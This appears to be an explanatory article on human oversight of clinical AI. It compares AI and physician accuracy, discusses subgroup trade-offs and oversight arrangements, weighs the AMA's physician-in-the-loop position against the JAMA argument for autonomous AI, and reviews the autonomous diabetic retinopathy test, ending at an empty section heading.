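# Human oversight of clinical AI that outperforms doctors or fails differently from them

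## What it means for a clinical AI to outperform a doctor

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that reads medical images, estimates a patient's risks, or advises on diagnosis and treatment. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law require it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. In medicine, the overseer is usually a doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to the BMJ (2026).

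Advice that doctors should check an AI's output is easy to defend while the doctor is the better diagnostician. Researchers now report that AI is better on some tasks, which makes it less clear what the doctor's check adds. The answer depends largely on how those researchers define "better".

### Kinds of clinical AI

An image reader takes a scan or photograph and marks what looks like disease. The mammography software that Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* colours suspicious areas of a breast X-ray and gives a score from 0 to 100. *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026) reports 1,039 radiology tools on the FDA's list of AI devices, nearly 80% of the total.

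A risk score turns facts about a patient into a probability. Some hospitals use one to warn of sepsis, and surgeons can use another, ADNEX, to estimate before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant.

Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can do a wider range of tasks, including questioning a patient, listing possible diagnoses, and proposing tests and treatment. Their open-ended answers are also harder to score than a mammogram reading, which is right or wrong about a cancer, because a treatment plan can be partly right.

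### The basic measures

The standard measures are calculated from counts of patients. The table below uses real figures from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). The ADNEX model gave each of 894 women a probability of malignancy, and "high risk" in the table means a probability of 10% or above.

| ADNEX result | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
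|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. ADNEX cleared 296 of the 460 women without cancer, or 64%. Both measures group people by whether they have the disease, which nobody knows at the time of the decision. Positive predictive value starts from the test result. It is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which for ADNEX was 414 of 578, or 72%.

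Positive predictive value falls steeply when a disease is rare. Almost half of these women had cancer, but in breast screening the figure is nearer six in a thousand. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* that, at the screening rate, pairs of radiologists reading in sequence would have a positive predictive value of only 3%, even with their specificity of 84%. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is misleading here because a program that called every woman healthy would be 99.4% accurate and find no cancers.

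Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the event happens. If a model gives a hundred women a 20% risk of cancer, about twenty of them should turn out to have it. ADNEX ranked women well, giving a woman with a malignant tumour a higher probability of cancer than a woman with a benign one 91% of the time. But its probabilities were too low, as the group had 23% more cancers than they implied. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would not change the ranking, but no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

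All of these figures depend on a reference standard, which is the test, outcome or expert judgement used to decide whether a diagnosis is right. For breast cancer, the standard is usually a tissue sample. For many other conditions, it is the opinion of other doctors, which makes it hard to establish that an AI is better than doctors.

### Better at what, and better than whom?

Whether a clinical AI outperforms a doctor depends first on the task. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, lists five tasks on which its authors think AI already rivals or outperforms physicians: drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. An AI that outperforms doctors on one of these does not necessarily outperform them on the others,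 and a doctor's job includes more than these five tasks. JMIR noted about one comparison of AI with doctors that the pressing decisions in an emergency department are often about who needs attention now and where the patient should go, and less often about the exact diagnosis.

Whether an AI outperforms doctors also depends on the comparator, the person or arrangement whose results it has to beat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a randomised study of AMIE, a research chatbot that interviews patients. In simulated text consultations, the AI took the history and left all individual advice to a supervising physician. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did the same job under the same restriction, and the supervisors strongly preferred the AI's consultations. But doctors do not normally take a history and then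 withhold their opinion, so the result applies to that division of labour and is only weak evidence about ordinary primary care.

Sometimes the realistic alternative to a clinical AI is not seeing a doctor. People with diabetes need regular checks for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness, but Retinal Physician reports that fewer than two-thirds of US adults with diabetes follow screening recommendations. An automated camera in a family doctor's office could be less accurate than a retina specialist and still find more disease, because it would examine people who would otherwise go unexamined.

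Comparisons also differ in the information each side has. The mammography software in Jung and colleagues' study had no earlier images or clinical information, while the radiologists' results came from their reports in routine care. Other comparisons can favor the AI, because a written case summary gives a language model findings that a clinician first had to notice and record.

The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. A surgeon who operates extensively at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Compared with operating extensively on every woman in the table, ADNEX spares 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation and misses 20 cancers. At nine to one, sparing those women is worth about 33 missed cancers, so the model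 does better. A surgeon who thinks a missed cancer is nineteen times as bad would value it at fewer than 16, so by her standard the model does worse. If she lowered the threshold to 5% to match her view, ADNEX would again do better than operating extensively on everyone. Van Calster and colleagues call the general form of this calculation net benefit. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%, so two doctors could agree on every number in a comparison between an AI and a colleague and still disagree about which did better.

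### From silent deployment to autonomous AI

Patient outcomes depend on the system's performance and on people's role in using its output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four arrangements.

In silent deployment, a hospital runs the AI on live patients but hides its outputs from those who give care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in Britain's National Health Service that began with a silent deployment. The software analysed the X-rays while radiologists worked as before, and the team looked at the AI's results afterwards. This is a safe way to measure accuracy on local patients, but it cannot show what clinicians would do with the output. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use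 in medicine* (2026) reports wide variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure.

In a clinician-in-the-loop system, a clinician reviews each AI output before it affects care. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one example, the MASAI trial, in which the software sent lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, so a human still read every image. In AMIE, another example, the supervising physician steps in after the conversation ends but before the patient receives any individual advice.

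When a clinician is "on the loop", the AI acts first and people review selected cases or overall results afterwards. For example, a system might phone patients to ask routine questions and pass worrying conversations to a nurse. Retinal Physician describes an eye-screening programme in which people recheck a random 10% of negative results.

An autonomous AI system is one whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. In 2018, the FDA approved an autonomous retinopathy test from the company now called Digital Diagnostics. Fortune (2024) describes the test as the first fully autonomous AI in any field of medicine. Doctors at Johns Hopkins have since used autonomous retinopathy screening in primary care. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) explains that a positive or unreadable result there leads to a referral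 to the eye institute.

The last two arrangements overlap. If a hospital audits one case in ten, the AI is autonomous in the other nine. Clinicians also still decide some cases under autonomy, because most autonomous systems use deferral, a rule by which the AI passes certain cases to a clinician. A system can also move from one arrangement to another. Utah has a pilot in which AI renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions. Under the plan described in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the AI would then work alone, deferring when uncertain. Poursoltan and colleagues caution against assuming that every system should move toward autonomy. They think that for many uses, keeping a clinician in the loop may remain the right arrangement permanently.

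Oversight includes more than reviewing individual cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the radiologist who corrects a report on one patient, the developer who watches thousands of results for drift (a change in performance over time), and the compliance officer who can order a hospital to retrain its model. The developer and compliance officer may never see a patient's scan, but they can stop an error that would otherwise recur every day.

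### A better average and a worse group

Suppose that group A makes up 90% of a hospital's patients and group B 10%, and that the disease is equally common in both. In this hypothetical example, the AI's sensitivity is 92% in group A and 70% in group B, while the clinicians' sensitivity is 85% in group A and 82% in group B. For every 1,000 people with the disease, the AI detects 898 cases and the clinicians detect 847, but among the 100 of those people who are in group B, the AI detects 70 cases and the clinicians detect 82.

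| | People with the disease | AI finds | Clinicians find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 828 (92%) | 765 (85%) |
| Group B | 100 | 70 (70%) | 82 (82%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 898 (89.8%) | 847 (84.7%) |

The AI outperforms clinicians by about five points on average but does twelve points worse than they do in group B. A hospital that replaced its clinicians with the AI would find 63 more cases in group A and 12 fewer in group B. Someone who saw only the average would not know about this trade, and whether it is acceptable is a moral question.

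The average also depends on this hospital's mix of patients. If the same AI and equally skilled clinicians worked where group B made up more than about 37% of patients, the clinicians would do better overall, even though nobody's performance had changed in either group. Using the AI for group A and clinicians for group B would find 910 cases, more than either finds alone. This assumes that the hospital has reliable figures for each group, knows which group each patient belongs to, and accepts the false alarms, which the example leaves out.

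A subgroup is a set of patients who share a feature such as age, sex, skin tone, language, disease type or hospital. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting performance for each subgroup as well as on average. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives a non-demographic example. A program that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer, could do well on typical cells but fail on an abnormal form most common in aggressive disease, where a correct answer matters most for treatment.

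### Equal accuracy, different errors

Even within one subgroup, two readers with the same error rate (how often they are wrong) can have different error patterns (which cases they get wrong). Suppose two readers each examine the same 100 cancers and miss ten. If they miss the same ten, a second reading adds nothing. If they have no misses in common, at least one of them catches each cancer, so together they could find all 100. Complementarity, in which human and AI together do better than either alone, depends on the error pattern.

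An AI can find more cancers than radiologists overall and still miss some that they find. Jung and colleagues studied 454 women who had survived one breast cancer and developed another in the opposite breast. The AI found 271 of the new cancers on mammograms and the radiologists found 243, a difference of six percentage points. Both found 205 of the cancers, only the AI found 66, only the radiologists found 38, and neither found 145. Replacing the radiologists with the AI would therefore have found 66 cancers that they missed but missed 38 that they found. Acting on every flag from either side would have found 309, or 68%, but would also have meant acting on both sides' false alarms. The AI raised 28 false alarms among 454 women without a new cancer, and radiologists had read 25 of those mammograms as negative.

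AI and human readers can also miss different kinds of cancer. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. The sample is small and was chosen because of the disagreement, so it reveals little about how often either errs, but it suggests that the AI and radiologists have different blind spots. A clinician may therefore catch some of the AI's mistakes, but may also overrule it on a cancer that humans tend to miss.

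### The governance question

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) states that AI alone can outperform humans assisted by the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but that these tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. If an AI does better than clinicians on average but worse for some patients, and makes different mistakes from clinicians, who should make which decisions, and who should check them? There are four main answers.

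One view is that a clinician should decide every case, with AI in support. The American College of Physicians and the American Medical Association hold this view, and the AMA's chief executive says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". A second view is that AI should act alone where it is better, because people who step in to correct a superior system are likely to make its results worse, according to the JAMA article. A third is that hospitals should divide patients and tasks between AI and clinicians according to which does better, with the AI passing to clinicians the cases it cannot settle. A fourth is that institutions should carry the main burden of oversight by testing, monitoring and if necessary withdrawing systems, because relying on busy clinicians to catch a complex system's errors rests on what the BMJ calls a "fragile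 assumption".

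## The case for a clinician deciding every case

Two large US medical associations hold that AI may advise but a physician must decide. The American Medical Association (AMA) explains in *Augmented intelligence in medicine* that its House of Delegates prefers to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence", meaning software that enhances human thinking and does not replace it.

*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a proposed AMA resolution (Tyroch, 2026), reprints the AMA's rule for clinical decisions. The rule calls for a "qualified human in the loop" who can intervene or override the AI. This must be a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without the AI. The more harm a decision could do, the earlier in the patient's care the physician's judgement should come in. The rule holds "with few exceptions", which it does not name.

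American Medical Association (AMA) delegates adopted the principle at their 2026 annual meeting that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to the AMA's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Pierce adds in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that such tools should work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. Philip Bernard of the Texas Medical Association told Pierce that replacing physicians' decisions with AI would eventually break down the patient-physician relationship.

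The American College of Physicians takes the same position. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* quotes the College as saying that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". Gitau reads the World Health Organization's principle of human autonomy as requiring that clinicians stay able to judge independently and that people make the final decision.

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a Sermo survey in which 99% of physicians wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. Physicians' preferences are weak evidence about what is best for patients.

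### Wachter's tiers of care

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, defends a less absolute version of this position in his book *A Giant Leap* (2026). The JAMA article summarizes his argument as ranking AI-aided physicians as the highest tier of care and AI alone as medicine's "economy class".

Wachter's case for the top tier is mostly about serious and complicated illness. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he expects anxious patients with such illnesses to value a relationship with another person. The book ends with the claim that patients will always need "a human guide", someone with clinical judgement who can also recognise their unspoken fears and coordinate their care across several teams.

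Wachter makes a smaller claim about results. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he compares basic AI care to a coach seat on an airplane: safe, generally effective and not very personal. People who could afford it would pay for human care, but he thinks they might get "maybe no greater clinical outcomes". The top tier might therefore be better only in comfort and attention. And if AI alone is more accurate than a physician using AI, as the JAMA article predicts, patients in that tier would be paying extra for worse decisions.

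Wachter does not want a doctor for everything either. He cites a study's estimate that a primary care doctor would need about 27 hours a day to deliver all the care that guidelines recommend. He asks Health Populi why a patient should have to see a doctor for a prescription if an AI can correctly diagnose high blood pressure or a urinary tract infection. So he sides with the AMA on complex illness but not on routine care.

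Five arguments support requiring a clinician to decide every case. Each can be judged separately, and most justify only a weaker requirement.

### Clinicians know things that are not in the record

In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, Parsons imagines a 68-year-old man, Tomás, with early prostate cancer. His doctor has treated him for years and knows that Tomás saw radiation treatment leave a friend diminished. That experience affects which treatment he would want, but a biopsy report would not mention it.

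Patients who describe their own symptoms to an AI can leave out important facts too. Wachter points out that doctors learn to reduce a hundred facts about a patient to the few that matter. A patient typing into a chatbot has no reason to know that an old illness or a medication is one of those few.

This argument is a particular problem for deferral, in which an AI passes unusual-looking cases to a clinician. If the deciding fact is missing from the record, the case can look ordinary, and the AI then has no basis for deferring it. This is a good argument for having a person meet every patient for whom a missing fact could change the decision.

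The person who finds the fact does not have to make the decision. A nurse could examine the patient and record what she notices. An AI can also ask questions, as AMIE did in its simulated consultations. And the argument is weak where the clinician never meets the patient, as when a radiologist reads a screening mammogram.

Records also contain much that clinicians miss. Wachter told Kahn (2026), in *AI*, that one patient in five has a record longer than *Moby-Dick*, which no doctor can read in the two minutes available. Software that reads the whole record may find information the doctor has not seen.

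### The right treatment depends on what the patient wants

Parsons separates diagnosis from management, which is deciding what to do about the diagnosis. He compares Tomás with Marcus, who is the same age and whose biopsy shows the same slow-growing tumour. Both can have surgery or radiation now, at some risk of incontinence and sexual problems, or have regular tests and be treated only if the cancer grows. Parsons cites a 15-year study in which fewer than 3 in 100 men died of their prostate cancer whichever course they took, although the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in those who were monitored.

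Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat than the tumour, so his doctor recommends monitoring, and he is relieved. An AI could diagnose both men perfectly and still be unable to determine which of them should have surgery.

Deciding when to biopsy a lung mass is similar. Suppose an AI correctly gives two patients a 30% chance of cancer. A needle biopsy now would probably show whether the mass is cancer, but it can cause a collapsed lung. Repeating the scan in three months instead avoids that risk but gives any cancer more time to grow.

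One patient thinks a delayed cancer diagnosis would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic as for ovarian tumours, she should have the biopsy if her risk of cancer is above 10%. The other has severe emphysema, so a collapsed lung from the biopsy could be dangerous, and he thinks an unnecessary biopsy would be just as bad as a delayed diagnosis. He should have the biopsy only if his risk is above 50%. If both have a 30% risk, she should have the biopsy now and he should wait.

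This argument holds only if somebody finds out what the patient cares about and the answer determines the decision. A doctor who knows the patient well may be the best person to do this, but a doctor can also substitute her own values for the patient's. Clinicians chose very different risk thresholds for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, and a woman whose surgeon never asks for her view gets whichever threshold that surgeon prefers.

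Parsons objects that AI does not know what a patient has been through or which risks the patient would accept, but an AI could ask the patient and then apply the answers consistently. His better point is that patients often work out what they want in conversation, over months, as their circumstances change. It is unclear whether they would do this as well with an AI as with a doctor they have known for ten years.

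People also build value judgments into an AI before any patient arrives. Wachter described to Kahn a choice between a $20,000 cancer treatment and a $200,000 one that adds six months to life expectancy and cures one patient in a hundred. Whether an AI should recommend the expensive treatment is a value judgment, and whoever configures the AI makes it for thousands of patients at once. Wachter also told Tradeoffs that a health system could earn more from an expensive drug and set up its software to push doctors towards it. A doctor reviewing one recommendation could easily miss that. The remedy is for people to set the system's goals openly in advance, which is a different job from deciding individual cases.

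### A second judge can catch the first one's mistakes

If a clinician and an AI make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's, as in the study of breast cancer survivors. Wachter told Kahn that an expert reading an AI's list of possible diagnoses might find that the first two are clever and had not occurred to him, and ignore the third because it is crazy. In an interview for Smith's *AI and Healthcare*, Wachter said that he would not accept an AI's diagnosis without checking its work.

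This explains the AMA's demand that the reviewer be able to do the job without the AI. Somebody who cannot read a scan alone is unlikely to notice when the software misreads it. Wachter worries about "never-skilling", in which young doctors rely on AI so early that they never learn to diagnose, so his department still teaches diagnosis. Clinicians also need practice to stay good at diagnosing, which is a reason to leave them some cases that an AI could handle.

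But a clinician who reviews the AI's advice helps only if she is more likely to reject bad advice than good, or if the mistakes she prevents are worse than the ones she adds. Wachter himself asks what should happen if studies show that adding the human makes performance worse.

Even if review works, it could be limited to cases where the AI is uncertain or a mistake would be serious. Wachter expects something like this in radiology in about ten years, with AI reading every film first and radiologists looking at the uncertain ones, perhaps 10%. The reviewer might not need to be human, since another AI with sufficiently different errors could do the same work.

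### Someone must answer to the patient

A patient harmed by a decision may want someone to explain what happened and put it right. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) includes accountability among the things technology alone cannot provide. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue that whoever makes a decision is usually accountable for it. A clinician who reviews and endorses the AI's output is therefore accountable, but if nobody does this, it becomes unclear who is, and the patient may have no recourse.

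One difficulty is that a clinician can be answerable for a decision without having much control over it. Wachter recounts to Health Populi a question from Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford. She asked whether it is fair for a patient to sue a physician over an AI's mistake when the AI had been right the last twenty times and the physician had learned to trust it. Having a physician to blame would not have made the patient's care any safer.

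AMA policy itself allows accountability without a physician's decision. The text Tyroch reprints requires developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept liability when their systems fail. A hospital could also name a physician who answers for an autonomous service, much as a senior doctor answers for trainees without seeing all their patients. So this argument requires an identifiable person or institution to be responsible for every case and able to change or stop the system, but not to decide every case.

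### A patient should be able to ask a person to reconsider

Brown and Yamoah argue that patients have a right to know when an autonomous AI is acting on them, to refuse it and to seek human review. They see these rights as an extension of informed consent, the rule that patients must understand and agree to what is done to them.

One of Brown and Yamoah's examples is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays in places with few radiologists. They report that patients do not learn that an AI read their X-ray, or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check. Brown and Yamoah worked from published accounts and did not interview patients, so they cannot tell how many would want such a check.

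A patient can have a claim to reconsideration even if the AI is more accurate than the person who hears the appeal. The patient may know a fact that the AI never received, or may want a human decision even if it is less accurate, just as patients may refuse a treatment that would help them. AMA policy includes a version of this right, under which patients should be able to request additional review from a licensed clinician when AI affects a medical decision.

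A person then has to hear appeals, but only from patients who ask. In Tanzania, having radiologists review every X-ray would defeat the purpose of the software, and hearing appeals would take far fewer of them. But patients appeal only when they know about a decision and doubt it. Someone with tuberculosis whom the software wrongly clears will probably go home reassured. Appeals therefore cannot replace other ways of finding missed disease.

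A middle option between universal review and review on request is to require a person whenever the decision goes against the patient. Pierce describes a 2025 Texas law that stops health insurers from using AI to decide, even partly, that care is not medically necessary. The ban does not cover approvals.

### The AMA's reply in August 2026

The JAMA article, published in August 2026, claimed that AI alone is likely to do better at medicine's thinking tasks than physicians using AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded in Axios the same week. He said he did not think performing a diagnostic test was the practice of medicine, and he called medicine an art. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. According to EMARKETER, his wider point was that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and needs human judgement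 and intuition.

Whyte is right that a list of tasks leaves out part of medicine, as the cases of Marcus and Tomás show. But this does not refute the claim that AI will do those tasks better. An AI could make the diagnosis alone, and a physician could then help the patient choose a treatment. Whyte's chest-pain question is also less decisive than it sounds, because a patient's answer might depend on whether the AI or the doctor was more accurate and on how long the wait for a doctor was.

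The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome. Wachter told Kahn that if clinicians feared for their jobs, some of their resistance would appear as concern for patient safety. Self-interest is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it does not make them wrong.

That week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework that is more flexible than Whyte's remarks. It keeps physicians responsible for weighing risks and for decisions that reflect each patient's preferences and goals. But its stated aim is not "to preserve every task physicians perform today", and it gives physicians a central role in working out which responsibilities they should keep and which technology can safely support. The American Medical Association's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* presents this as an initial direction, not a detailed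 plan. The framework lists no clinical decisions that physicians could give up.

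## The case for letting AI act alone where it is better

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the JAMA article that Whyte was answering, argues for taking the physician out of some decisions. Its lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House adviser on health policy. He wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the university; Neal Khosla, who runs the online primary care company Curai Health; and Neal's father, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist.

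### The argument

One argument for letting AI act alone begins with five tasks at which its proponents think AI already matches or beats physicians. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians tested on a subset of the cases did so 16% of the time, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

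They then claim that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor makes the results worse. Emanuel explains in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who changes its answer is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

Suppose a doctor catches half of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases. The doctor corrects 500 of them and adds 90 of her own, so her review leaves 410 fewer errors. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, it makes only 10 mistakes, and she corrects 5 and adds about 100. Her review stops reducing errors once the AI's error rate falls below about 2%.

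That argument works for an AI that is almost always right, but o3 was not on those complex cases. At 60% accuracy, review lowers accuracy only if doctors make correct answers wrong at more than two-thirds the rate at which they fix wrong ones. For hard cases, the argument therefore also depends on doctors being bad at telling which of the AI's answers are wrong. The authors base this claim on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with human-AI teams and on research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when the machine is known to be more accurate.

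They also expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose their skills. Continued rapid improvement is a forecast. Hospitals can partly prevent the loss of skills by making sure doctors keep using them, but letting AI act alone would also deprive doctors of practice. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need doctors who can work without AI during a power failure or a cyberattack.

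The paper concludes that AI will probably be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, and that regulators, insurers and medical schools should prepare now. It objects to having clinicians monitor the AI and step in when needed ("on the loop"), as well as to having them approve each decision ("in the loop"). But its evidence is about people changing individual answers, so it gives no reason to stop auditing a system's overall results.

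### What the authors concede

The argument for letting AI act alone does not extend to surgery, childbirth or colonoscopy. It also excludes radiology, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Medical Economics lists other concessions: a few recent studies still found physicians equal to AI or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and cases with atypical features, and language models remain unpredictable when testers deliberately try to make them fail.

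Supporters' largest concession is that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. The cardiologist Eric Topol responded that the claim "remains unproven", and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that studies of simulated cases do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Emanuel answers that the rules on liability, approval and payment prevent the necessary trials.

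He is partly right, but a hospital can measure a diagnostic AI's accuracy through silent deployment without giving it any authority. This is harder for an AI that takes histories, because it has to talk to patients. Even then, a trial could record what the AI would have done alone while having a physician check its plan before anyone acted on it.

Two of the authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. Sharma, in *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS*, asks whether this is "not the strongest possible conflict of interest". The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that a good remedy for all of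 them would be a rebuttal by someone without a conflict.

The authors' interests are a reason to examine how they chose their evidence. Epocrates reports that they set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is defensible, since a newer model may succeed where an older one failed, but it relies on an expectation about newer models in place of a measured result.

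In a related essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla says that doctors supervise the AI at the start-up he has funded. He also makes a more modest proposal, to experiment with medical care in which AI is in control. One can support that without accepting the forecast for 2030.

### A test that has worked alone since 2018

The autonomous retinopathy test that the FDA authorised in 2018 is an example of such care. The test, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, checks whether an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy has more than a mild form of it. Clinic staff take two photographs of each retina with a specified model of camera. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* explains that, if the photographs are good enough, the software gives either a positive result, and the patient is sent to an eye specialist,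 or a negative one, and the patient repeats the test in a year.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Specialist photographers took wider images and a scan of the retina's layers, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the AI's answers. The system's maker, where Abràmoff was an employee and shareholder, paid for the trial, but an outside firm kept the software locked throughout.

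Full results were available for 819 people. The AI flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87%, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 90%. It caught everyone with the more advanced grades of retinopathy, but missed 3 of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. Its sensitivity was above the 85% target, but the margin of error ran from 82% to 91%, and the statistical test was designed only to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less.

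An almost identical version had reached 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a stricter reference standard and partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff. If a system with such a narrow task can lose ten points between the laboratory and the clinic, language models that do well on written cases could lose more.

The system also has a rule for when it cannot answer. If the photographs are poor, the operator retakes them, then widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries again. In the trial, 4% of the people whom the Wisconsin readers could grade still got no result from the AI, and 10 of those 33 had the disease. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, requires the clinic to retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist.

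Several features of the task make the remaining errors easier to tolerate. A specialist examines everyone with a positive result before treatment, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit, not an operation. Only a negative result takes effect without a clinician, and because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, next year's test may catch what this year's missed. A system called ChestLink divides the work similarly, reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The European Union has approved it, according to *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*.

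Because the software looks only for retinopathy, it can also miss glaucoma that an eye specialist might notice. In the trial, it cleared six people with a possible sign of glaucoma, and the researchers estimated that about two of them had the disease. The FDA therefore warns that a negative result does not replace other eye care.

The maker accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* credits the underlying principle to Abràmoff and colleagues. They proposed that the maker of an autonomous AI should be liable for harm when a clinic uses it properly and for its approved purpose, and that the clinic should be responsible for using it properly. A doctor who uses an AI only as an assistant would remain liable for the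 decision.

The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the test, but one retinopathy program's success does not show that another will work. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* evaluated a different program in India. That program detected only 9 of 34 cases of macular oedema, a swelling that can destroy central vision. It also graded 46 of the 50 eyes whose images human graders had judged unreadable, and a program that almost never declines to answer passes few patients to anyone who could catch its mistakes.

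### When the alternative is no doctor

The argument from access is that AI should be compared with the care patients now get, and many Americans with diabetes get no eye exam. Even an exam can miss diabetic eye disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale.

Suppose 1,000 people have retinopathy that needs attention and half of them see a specialist. At 73% sensitivity, the specialists would find 365 cases, and even if they missed nothing they would find only 500. An AI with 87% sensitivity that tested 750 of the 1,000 at their family doctor's office would find about 650.

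But some of that gain comes from the camera, and clinics can also send retinal photographs to a human reader elsewhere. The advantage of the autonomous test over remote reading is that patients get an answer before they leave. This may matter because finding disease helps only if the patient returns for treatment. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes one US study in which 35.5% of 279 patients screened with AI had a follow-up within three months, compared with 12% of 117 others. However, the study did not assign patients at random, and its AI worked alongside human graders.

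The access argument would hold even if the JAMA article were wrong about AI outperforming doctors, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It justifies offering AI to people who would otherwise wait months or see nobody, but gives no reason to take doctors away from people who have them. It also depends on the shortage of doctors being real and hard to fix. A health system that stopped hiring doctors because it had AI could not use the resulting shortage to justify the AI.

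### Is medicine like chess?

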